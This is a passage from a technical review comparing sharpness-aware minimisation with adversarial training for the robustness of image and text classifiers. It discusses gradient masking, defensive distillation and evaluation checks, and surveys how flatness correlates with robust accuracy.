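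Both papers also report adversarial training at smaller budgets, which is a fairer comparison. Wei and colleagues' results under ten-step PGD were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 1/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 78.0 | 19.6 | 3.0 |
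| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 31.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 gave clean accuracy 0.1 points below standard training and 0.2 below SAM with ρ = 0.4, both within the reported variation between runs. Under attacks that change each value by up to 1/255, it kept 82.2% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for SAM. At 2/255, it kept 61.7%, compared with 15.6%. The protection extended beyond the training budget, since an attack that changes every value by 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 55/255, more than three times that of the perturbations used in training.

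SAM with ρ = 0.1 has about one point higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its gain in robustness over standard training at 1/255 is only a third as large as with ρ = 0.4. Light adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 gave 72.1% clean accuracy and 58.6% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Training at an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 gave 74.3% and 57.9%, and SAM with ρ = 0.4 gave 78.7% and 25.4%. Light ℓ2 training therefore had 4.4 points lower clean accuracy than SAM but 32.5 points higher robust accuracy. It was also slightly more robust in this test than training at 8/255, which reached 52.4% and lost far more clean accuracy.

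How often attacks occur determines which is the better choice. Suppose an attacker perturbs a fraction q of the CIFAR-100 images that a classifier receives, always at this small ℓ2 budget. The overall accuracy of each network is then

SAM: 78.7 − 53.3q

Light ℓ2 adversarial training: 74.3 − 16.4q

The two classify the same number of images correctly when q, the share of images attacked, is about 0.12. SAM does better below that share, and adversarial training does better above it. If the network trained at 128/255 replaces the lighter one, the two are equal at about 0.31, which shows how much the original comparison favours SAM. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a mistake that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than an accidental one.

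One-step adversarial training, which attacks each training image with a single FGSM step, also works well at small budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain FGSM training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 gave 90.8% clean accuracy and 74.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and 87.9% and 61.6% at 4/255. Clean accuracy was several points lower than SAM usually achieves, but robust accuracy at 2/255 was almost five times what Wei and colleagues measured for SAM on a smaller network with a weaker attack.

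At 8/255, plain FGSM training gave 84.9% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. The paper's variant, which changes the norm used for the training attack, avoided this and reached 79.8% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy. Fifty-step PGD overestimated the variant's robust accuracy by nine points, at 51.3%, so the choice of evaluation attack can matter as much as the choice between training methods.

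On CIFAR-10, light adversarial training is a better defence than SAM, even for someone unwilling to lose clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SAM is a reasonable choice if attacks are rare and weak and a few points of clean accuracy matter a great deal. SAM is better described as an improvement on SGD than as a substitute for adversarial training.

### Segmentation and text

Zhang and colleagues also tested SAM on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The PGD attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 1.

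On the Stanford Background dataset of outdoor scenes, SAM scored almost five points higher than adversarial training on clean images and only 0.3 points lower under the ℓ∞ attack. SAM with ρ = 0.02 scored 64.8 on clean images and 58.7 under attack, compared with 59.9 and 59.0 for adversarial training at 1/255 and 64.0 and 57.3 for SGD. However, the attack lowered SGD's score by less than seven points, so there was little damage for any defence to prevent.

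On VOC2012, a dataset of everyday objects, the same attack did far more damage and SAM helped much less than adversarial training:

| Training on VOC2012 | Clean mIoU | mIoU under PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | mIoU under PGD, ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.9 | 37.7 | 47.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 68.6 | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 64/255 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 58.4 |

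Adversarial training at the ℓ2 budget scored 8.3 points lower than SAM on clean data but 16.5 points higher under the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ version had a poor trade-off between clean and robust performance, and it scored slightly lower than SAM under the ℓ2 attack.

SAM's best results relative to adversarial training are on text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They attacked it with two search algorithms that replace words, particle swarm optimisation (PSO) and an improved genetic algorithm (IGA). A lower attack success rate means a more robust model.

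| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PSO success rate (%) | IGA success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| With PSO examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| With IGA examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |
| With TextFooler examples | 83.6 | 21.1 | 72.9 |

Training on examples from one attack gave the best protection against that attack but did not always help against the other. SAM came close to the best result against both attacks and had the highest clean accuracy. But the adversarial training here was fairly weak, because it added examples from existing attacks to the training data, whereas PGD training for images searches for new ones at every update. The IGA attack also succeeded against SAM about three-quarters of the time. The result is promising, but the experiment covers only one small model and one dataset, so it does not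 show that SAM generally beats adversarial training on text.

### Conflicting results on corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that SAM is much more robust than adversarial training to realistic disturbances in images, such as fog, snow and blur. Unlike adversarial examples, these corruptions are not chosen to deceive the network. On a sample from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10's test set, SGD scored 34.9%, SAM 32.6% and ASAM 36.7%, while the adversarially trained networks scored 15.7% for ℓ∞ and 23.1% for ℓ2.

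Other published figures are very different. Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, measured 74.1% accuracy with SGD and 75.8% with SAM for a similar ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports that training on FGSM examples reduced average error from 30.5% (69.5% accuracy) with ordinary training to 24.1%, so adversarial training helped in this case.

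Differences in method can't easily explain such a gap. Zhang and colleagues used nine types of corruption at the middle of five severity levels, while the other two papers used all 15 types. It is implausible that a network with 84.5% accuracy on clean images would score only 15.7% on moderately corrupted ones, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. A mistake in preparing the images would produce numbers like these, though the published results don't show whether that happened. Aizawa and Hayashi also found that SAM improved on SGD, by 1.7 points, but the claim that adversarial training greatly harms performance on corrupted images is unreliable.

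## Tests of whether flatness only hides gradients from the attacker

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because one exists and the attack doesn't find it. Gradient masking causes the second kind of failure. Flat-minimum defences need checking for it because extreme confidence both flattens the loss around the weights and removes the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow.

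### How confidence stalls a gradient attack

Let zᵢ be the network's score (or logit) for class i, pᵢ the probability it gives that class, and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Every term contains the probability of a wrong class or the total for all of them. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9999%, the loss gradient is about a million times smaller than the gradients of the scores.

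A small gradient does not by itself stop FGSM or ℓ∞ PGD, because both use only the sign of each entry. With two classes, the gradient is (1 − p_y) times the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so its signs don't depend on confidence. Rounding, however, can weaken or stop these attacks. Suppose the correct class leads by 20 in score. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. This removes the term that lowers the correct score from the gradient, leaving only the term that raises the wrong one. With a lead of more than about 104, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays where it started.

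This happened in the published model whose scores Croce and Hein divided by a constant. Before the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the rounding errors and choose a new constant at each step to keep the gap between the two highest scores fixed at t. With two classes, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at 0.28 when t ≈ 1.28 and falls to 0.00000004 by t = 20. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this rescaling were stronger than those with the plain cross-entropy loss.

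### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking is defensive distillation, a defence from 2016 that trains one network on the outputs of another:

1. Train a first network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image. A digit might be 80% a seven and 20% a one.
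3. Train a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

During training, the second network has to produce scores about T times larger than usual to make up for the division. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large scores, so the network's predictions become extremely confident. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) recounts that the defence defeated every attack known at the time.

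Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation within months, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They used MNIST and a temperature of 100. The absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. An existing attack, which changes a few pixels completely and aims for a chosen wrong digit, succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network.

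The attack failed because of a superficial flaw. It followed the gradients of the scores and treated all changes in score as equally important. Raising a class's score from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, whereas lowering the top score from 10 to 0 changes the output drastically. Distillation made the scores larger, which made this flaw much worse. Following the gradients of the probabilities would avoid the flaw, but those gradients had vanished. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T inside the attack and made a small change to how it picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

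The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images when used against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but distillation clearly gave no real protection. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to find out why existing attacks fail against it and whether a small modification would make them work.

### Flattening a network without changing its decisions

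Walter and colleagues obtained the same effect as distillation without changing the training, by multiplying the last layer's weights in a trained network by a factor s. This makes the network more confident but changes none of its decisions, so its adversarial examples stay the same.

Unlike the rescalings that Dinh and colleagues described, scaling the last layer alone does affect relative sharpness, because it changes the network's probabilities.

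For fixed features, relative sharpness is proportional to ‖w‖²Σp(1 − p), the squared size of the last layer's weights times the network's uncertainty. Take two classes and an original ‖w‖² of 1. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.9, the sum is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Doubling the weights squares the odds, from 9 to 81, so the probability rises to about 0.988 and the sum falls to 0.024. Since ‖w‖² is now 4, the product is about 0.096. An image with a probability of 0.6 behaves differently:

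| Factor applied to the weights | ‖w‖²Σp(1 − p), original confidence 0.9 | ‖w‖²Σp(1 − p), original confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.00000006 | 3.35 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.000008 |

Doubling the weights makes the loss flatter wherever the original confidence exceeds about 0.84 and sharper elsewhere. The boundary between the classes is the same in every row of the table.

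Walter and colleagues tested factors from 0.25 to 50 on four types of network, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with a deliberately weak form of PGD, which took 25 steps of 0.001 within an ℓ2 budget of 0.025. The original network's accuracy under this attack was 90.33%. They then measured the loss of each scaled network along the attack paths. The loss rose less as the factor increased, and at large factors the rise was close to zero for most images.

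For individual images, the loss of the network scaled by 50 stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. A two-class calculation gives the same pattern, with the sharp rise starting around the decision boundary. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 and each attack step cuts the lead by 1. After three steps, the loss is 0.31 in the original network but 0.00005 in a network with scores ten times larger. After four steps, the image is on the boundary and the loss is 0.69 in both. After six steps, the loss is 2.1 in the original network and 20 in the scaled one.

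On CIFAR-10, the width of the flat stretch was strongly related to the sharpness measured at the unmodified image in the original network, with flatter images having wider stretches. The relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. So within one network, flatness gives some indication of which images are easier to attack, but the stretches were too narrow to prevent misclassification at ordinary budgets.

A second experiment multiplied the network's weights by factors of up to 100 and attacked it with ten-step PGD, a standard attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy rose from 0% for the original network to 93% with the weights multiplied by 100, the same as the accuracy on unmodified images. Across all the factors, lower relative sharpness went with higher measured robustness. But the true robust accuracy was 0% throughout, because the scaled networks make the same decisions as the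 original, so the adversarial examples PGD had found for the original fooled them every time.

Walter and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the flat geometry. Rounding is probably the more direct cause, because scaling makes the gradient tiny but shouldn't change its direction much in exact arithmetic.

An adversarially trained ResNet had flat stretches about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but its Hessian trace was slightly higher, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6. Ranking the two by curvature would therefore have favoured the ordinary network, even though it is less robust. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

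### The Uncanny Valley

Sharpness also changes during an attack. Walter and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255 and computed relative sharpness at every step. As its formula implies, relative sharpness rose at first, peaked where the predicted label changed, and then dropped almost to zero. The loss kept rising and then levelled off. They call the flat region at the end of the path the "Uncanny Valley" because the loss surface there looks as stable as it does around a well-classified image, but the network is confidently wrong.

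In Walter and colleagues' earlier paper, sharpness peaked at around the third attack step for all four network types on CIFAR-10. A single step often ended in the sharp region, which fits FGSM's reputation as a weak attack. On CIFAR-100, the unmodified images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one. The pattern was less clear for three language models, where attacks on prompts rarely reached a truly flat region, perhaps because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts and the available attacks were weaker.

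The earlier paper also follows attacks on WideResNets trained adversarially at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Under a 20-step attack at 12/255, networks trained below 4/255 behaved much like ordinary ones, except that the peak came later. Those trained above 5/255 were still in sharp regions when the attack ended. A 50-step attack at 24/255 could find flat regions in adversarially trained networks too, so adversarial training had moved the valley further from the original image but had not removed it.

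### Checks for a flat-minimum defence

Flatness and gradient masking can have the same cause, so high accuracy under FGSM or ordinary PGD is weak evidence that a flat-minimum defence works. A convincing evaluation would include several other tests.

- **An attack loss that ignores the scale of the scores.** The difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, is −(z_y − max zᵢ)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where the maximum runs over the wrong classes and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 50 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike. A simpler loss from Carlini and Wagner, max zᵢ − z_y, involves no exponentials and so avoids the usual vanishing gradient, but it still depends on scale. Over 43 models, it was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better.

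- **Attacks that don't use the defended network's gradients.** Square Attack needs only the network's outputs. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a different network, for instance one with the same design and standard training, and tries them on the defended one. If either does better than PGD at the same budget, PGD is failing. A transfer attack would have exposed Walter and colleagues' scaled networks at once.

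- **More steps and more random starts.** Robust accuracy should stop falling before the evaluation ends. This test isn't enough by itself, since a zero gradient is still zero after a thousand steps. Croce and Hein also found that PGD's loss tends to level off after a few steps, so a large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

- **Larger budgets, until accuracy reaches zero.** An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. If an attack leaves accuracy above that level, the attack is at fault.

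- **Attacks adapted to the defence.** The attacker should know how the defence works and try to exploit it.

Walter and colleagues' preliminary detector for adversarial examples shows why the last test matters. It flags an image by comparing relative sharpness with a threshold, and it distinguished attacked CIFAR-10 images from unmodified ones with 92% accuracy. But as an attack continues, sharpness falls from its peak almost to zero, passing through values typical of unmodified images. An attacker who knows about the detector could stop at those values, with the image already misclassified. Walter and colleagues leave a full evaluation of the detector to later work.

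### What the SAM results rule out

Zhang and colleagues ran much better tests on SAM than most flat-minimum defences have received. They used AutoAttack, which includes a scale-independent loss and a gradient-free attack, and runs its gradient-based attacks for 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. They also used Pixle, which needs no gradients but rearranges pixels instead of staying within a norm budget, so its results cannot be compared directly with PGD's.

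If SAM mainly hid gradients, ten-step PGD would overestimate its robustness by much more than it overestimates SGD's, and switching to AutoAttack would remove most of SAM's advantage. Zhang and colleagues' figures at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 allow this comparison:

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD (%) | Further drop under AutoAttack (points) | CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD (%) | Further drop under AutoAttack (points) |
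|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 41.5 | 9.8 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 24.1 | 4.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 53.4 | 5.3 | 25.6 | 5.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 58.6 | 6.8 | 31.8 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 84.8 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 0.6 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD overestimated the SGD network's robustness more than any SAM network's. With ρ = 0.4, SAM's lead over SGD grew from 17.1 points under PGD to 20.1 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it shrank only slightly, from 14.8 points to 14.0. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients therefore can't explain SAM's lead. A better attack might reduce every network's robust accuracy, but to eliminate the lead on CIFAR-10 it would have to reduce the SAM network's by about 20 points more than the SGD network's.

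The one-step results fit this conclusion. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, replacing FGSM with ten-step PGD lowered accuracy by 25.5 points for SGD and by 13.2 points for SAM with ρ = 0.4, so SAM's advantage over SGD was larger under the stronger attack.

SAM also seems to make networks less confident, whereas defensive distillation made them more confident. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM counteracts networks' tendency towards overconfidence. Their theoretical analysis suggests that SAM implicitly maximises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, spreading them more evenly. Less confident networks have larger cross-entropy gradients, other things being equal, so SAM should make this kind of masking less likely.

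Neither SAM study tested a full series of budgets, but Wei and colleagues' results at a budget of 2/255 also suggest that gradient attacks work against SAM networks. On CIFAR-100, PGD succeeded on about 92% of the images that their SAM network with ρ = 0.4 classified correctly, which would be very unlikely if the gradients were useless. A full series would still be worthwhile, mainly to measure where the protection ends.

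The SAM experiments don't include transfer attacks or attacks adapted to SAM. The lack of adapted attacks is a fairly small gap, because SAM changes only how the network is trained and produces an ordinary classifier, with no detector, added noise or image filter for an attacker to get around. Transfer attacks would be more informative, because they could help settle what SAM protects against.

### Real protection against a narrow kind of attack

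Ruling out masking does not establish Zhang and colleagues' proposal that SAM networks rely on more robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, which distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. Some add or remove patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, and these tend to fool other networks trained on the same data. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit irregular blind spots in one set of weights.

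To test whether an attack fools only its target or other networks too, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks from different random starting weights and average their outputs. They measure how far the average prediction moves between the original image and the attacked one, then divide by the typical distance between unmodified images of the two classes. A result near 0 means the attack has fooled only its target, and a result near 1 means the other networks also classify the image as a different kind of object. The measure relies on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn much the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to fall between the two extremes.

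Crawford and colleagues found that "bugs", adversarial examples made specifically not to fool other networks, were fragile. In one test, they made adversarial examples at 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Bugs kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many of the successful attacks at small budgets exploited bugs (blind spots in the network), while those at larger budgets mostly manipulated predictive patterns. Adversarial training protected against bugs and also raised the budget needed to manipulate predictive patterns to about 32/255. SAM protected only against bugs. This would explain why SAM helps at 1/255 and much less at 2/255, since an attacker with a larger budget can manipulate predictive patterns instead.

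Crawford and colleagues' explanation also predicts that adversarial examples which transfer well between ordinary networks will fool a SAM network about as often as they fool another ordinary network. If SAM networks also resisted those examples, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would look stronger.

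## Measurements of flatness and robustness across many trained models

Several research groups have trained dozens or hundreds of networks in different ways, measured the flatness of each and checked whether the flatter networks were more robust. Most of these networks were adversarially trained, so the results mainly address whether flatness explains why some adversarially trained networks are more robust than others. They provide only indirect evidence on whether flat minima could replace adversarial training.

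### Robust accuracy and the robust generalisation gap

The studies disagree partly because they try to predict different quantities, such as robust accuracy on test images or the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. A small gap is not in itself a good sign, because an undefended network that fails on every attacked image in both the training and test data has a gap of zero.

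Large gaps usually come from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy still rises. Stutz and colleagues trained a baseline ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 150 epochs. Its robust test accuracy peaked around epoch 60 and then declined. At the end of training, its robust accuracy was 89.3% on training images and 37.2% on test images, a gap of 52.1 points. Early stopping, which uses the network saved at its best point, gave a robust test accuracy of 45.4%.

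### Measuring flatness in the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues measure flatness in the robust loss, the average cross-entropy loss after an attack on each image, which is also what adversarial training tries to minimise. They compute both the average rise and the worst-case rise in this loss when the weights change. They call these average-case and worst-case flatness, although a higher number means a sharper minimum. In both, the change to each layer can be at most ξ times the length of that layer's weight vector. The average rise is computed as follows:

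1. Take a batch of 128 test images and draw a random change for every layer, with ξ = 0.5.
2. Attack the images again with 20-step PGD, this time against the changed network, and record the loss. Reusing the old adversarial examples would underestimate it, because the changed network has different weak points.
3. Average the loss over ten random draws.
4. Subtract the robust loss of the unchanged network, which comes from 20-step PGD with ten random starts.

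The worst-case rise is the largest found in ten attempts. Each time, an optimiser changes the weights and the images together for 20 steps. These changes do far more damage than random ones, so ξ is only 0.00075.

Because the limit is relative, rescaling a layer rescales the allowed change too. When Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the convolutional weights of their baseline, the worst-case rise stayed between 6.48 and 6.50 and the average rise between 1.21 and 1.36. Other rewritings can still affect the measures. For example, the row shift that Opazo describes would lengthen the last layer's weights and so enlarge the allowed change.

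### Flatter robust loss and higher robust accuracy

Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between the average rise and the robust loss on test images, so flatter networks resisted attacks better. The correlation was 0.54 for the worst-case rise, and 0.27 for the average rise measured on ordinary images instead of attacked ones. The last figure is the most relevant to flat-minimum defences, since SAM and Entropy-SGD normally flatten the loss on ordinary images.

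Once overfitting began in the baseline run, the robust test loss rose and the weights became less flat by both measures, so early stopping selected flatter weights. Pre-trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, were flatter and more robust than the networks Stutz and colleagues trained, even though they used different architectures.

The results below cover some of their methods. TRADES penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. All the robust accuracies are measured against AutoAttack.

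| Adversarial training method | Robust accuracy, training images (%) | Robust accuracy, test images (%) | Average rise | Worst-case rise | Test images, with early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.3 | 37.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 45.4 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 46.0 |
| SiLU activation function | 94.4 | 40.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 46.3 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 43.1 |
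| TRADES | 84.2 | 43.3 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 46.6 |
| AWP | 56.9 | 45.7 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 46.4 |
| AutoAugment (strong data augmentation) | 52.1 | 46.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.5 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1 |

The trend is clear but has exceptions. The SiLU network was sharper than the baseline by the average measure but slightly more robust. Entropy-SGD had the lowest average rise of all 19 methods listed but only middling robustness.

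Early stopping removes most of the differences. Six of these eight methods then have robust accuracies between 45.4% and 46.6%, a difference of only 12 images in the 1,000 tested. Entropy-SGD does worse than the early-stopped baseline. Flatness in these networks therefore seems to indicate mostly how badly each one overfitted, and less how robust a method can be at its best.

### A survey of 1,344 networks

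In 2023, Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested flatness alongside many other possible predictors on a much larger set of networks. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings:

- architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets)
- training method (standard, basic adversarial training, TRADES or MART)
- number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
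- optimiser (SGD or AWP)
- batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation (with or without)
- extra training data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

Judging by the size of the grid, 192 of the networks had standard training. Robust accuracy was measured with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The main target was the gap, which ranged from 0 to 70 points.

Kim and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, they check whether the one with the higher value of a measure also has the larger gap:

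τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

If τ is 1, the two rankings are identical, and if it is −1, they are reversed. It tends to be smaller than Pearson's coefficient for the same data. With normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a τ of about 0.65.

Pooling different kinds of network can reverse a trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three adversarially trained networks have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 20, 30 and 40 points. Three undefended networks have sharpness values of 8, 9 and 10 and gaps of 0, 1 and 2 points. Within each group, sharper networks have larger gaps, so τ is 1. But in all nine pairs that mix the groups, the sharper network has the smaller gap, so τ for all six networks is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

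Kim and colleagues therefore also calculate τ in smaller groups. One method varies a single setting, such as the number of attack steps, and keeps the other seven fixed. The results vary widely, partly because a comparison between two networks can only give 1 or −1. For SAM's sharpness measure, varying the number of steps gave an average τ of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the sharper network had the larger gap in about 60% of pairs. Their preferred method fixes one setting and pools the other seven. It gives steadier results, but any of the pooled settings can still cause Simpson's paradox.

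### Which flatness measures predicted anything

Kim and colleagues computed every measure on the training images. In the table, a positive τ for the gap means that sharper networks had larger gaps, as the usual account of flat minima predicts. A positive τ for robust accuracy means that sharper networks were more robust. The middle column covers only networks with an average cross-entropy loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which excludes the non-robust ones.

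| Sharpness measure | τ with gap, all networks | τ with gap, robust networks only | τ with robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM sharpness, ordinary images | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| ASAM sharpness, ordinary images | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| SAM sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| ASAM sharpness, attacked images | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Average rise in robust loss (Stutz and colleagues) | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
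| Sensitivity to weight noise, ordinary images | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Most correlations with the gap are weak, and several have the wrong sign for the usual account. Only sensitivity to weight noise on attacked images stands out. It is 1/σ′, where σ′ is the largest amount of random weight noise that raises the error rate by less than ten percentage points. (Kim and colleagues describe higher values as flatter, but the formula implies the opposite, and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* also treats lower values of such a measure as flatter.)

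This measure works mainly by separating robust networks, which scored above 5, from non-robust ones, which scored below 5. A network that already misclassifies more than 90% of attacked images cannot lose ten percentage points of accuracy on them, however noisy its weights become, so σ′ is very large and the network counts as very flat. Excluding the non-robust networks reduced τ from 0.59 to 0.26.

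Among robust networks trained without early stopping, SAM's measure on ordinary images was clearly negatively correlated with the gap, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. With early stopping, the correlation was close to zero. This may be because a network that overfits becomes very confident about its training images, which flattens the loss around those images while the gap grows.

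How well a network fits its attacked training images predicts the gap better than any flatness measure. The average loss on those images had a τ of −0.78 with the gap, so the networks with the closest fits tended to have the largest gaps. This correlation is partly a result of defining the gap as robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Robust accuracy reached 100% on training images but never exceeded 65% on test images, so much of the variation in the gap comes from differences in training accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with nearly equal losses on attacked training images, the flatness measures had average correlations with the gap between −0.25 and 0.05.

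The size of the loss gradient with respect to the input was the best predictor of the gap in that comparison (τ = −0.35). Networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps, but also slightly lower robust test accuracy (τ = −0.17). The smaller gaps are therefore not clear evidence against the argument that flat minima help by limiting input gradients.

Flatness did better at predicting robust test accuracy, though the numbers appear only in the appendix. Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the robust networks, using the loss on attacked training images plus one other measure. Sensitivity to weight noise on attacked images explained 48% of the variance in robust test accuracy and ASAM sharpness on ordinary images explained 41%, compared with 9% for the input gradient. One can't tell from these percentages whether flatter or sharper networks were more robust.

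Kim and colleagues also analysed more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They single out the input gradient and several measures of the network's margin, or confidence in the correct class, as consistent predictors across the three datasets. None of these is a flatness measure.

### Reconciling the two surveys

The surveys' results agree more than their main conclusions do. Kim and colleagues found a τ of −0.42 between the average rise in robust loss and robust test accuracy, so networks with a flatter robust loss tended to be more robust in their collection too. They note that this measure predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the robust generalization gap.

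Across the 19 methods that Stutz and colleagues list, the Spearman correlation between the average rise and the gap in robust accuracy is 0.87, so sharper networks had larger gaps. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, with a τ of −0.36.

The choice of networks explains part of the difference. Every network in Stutz and colleagues' table was adversarially trained, whereas Kim and colleagues included undefended ones, which have almost no gap because they fail on both training and test images. Excluding the non-robust networks weakens the correlation from −0.36 to −0.15, and grouping networks by the number of attack steps weakens it to −0.10. Neither change makes it positive, so something else must contribute.

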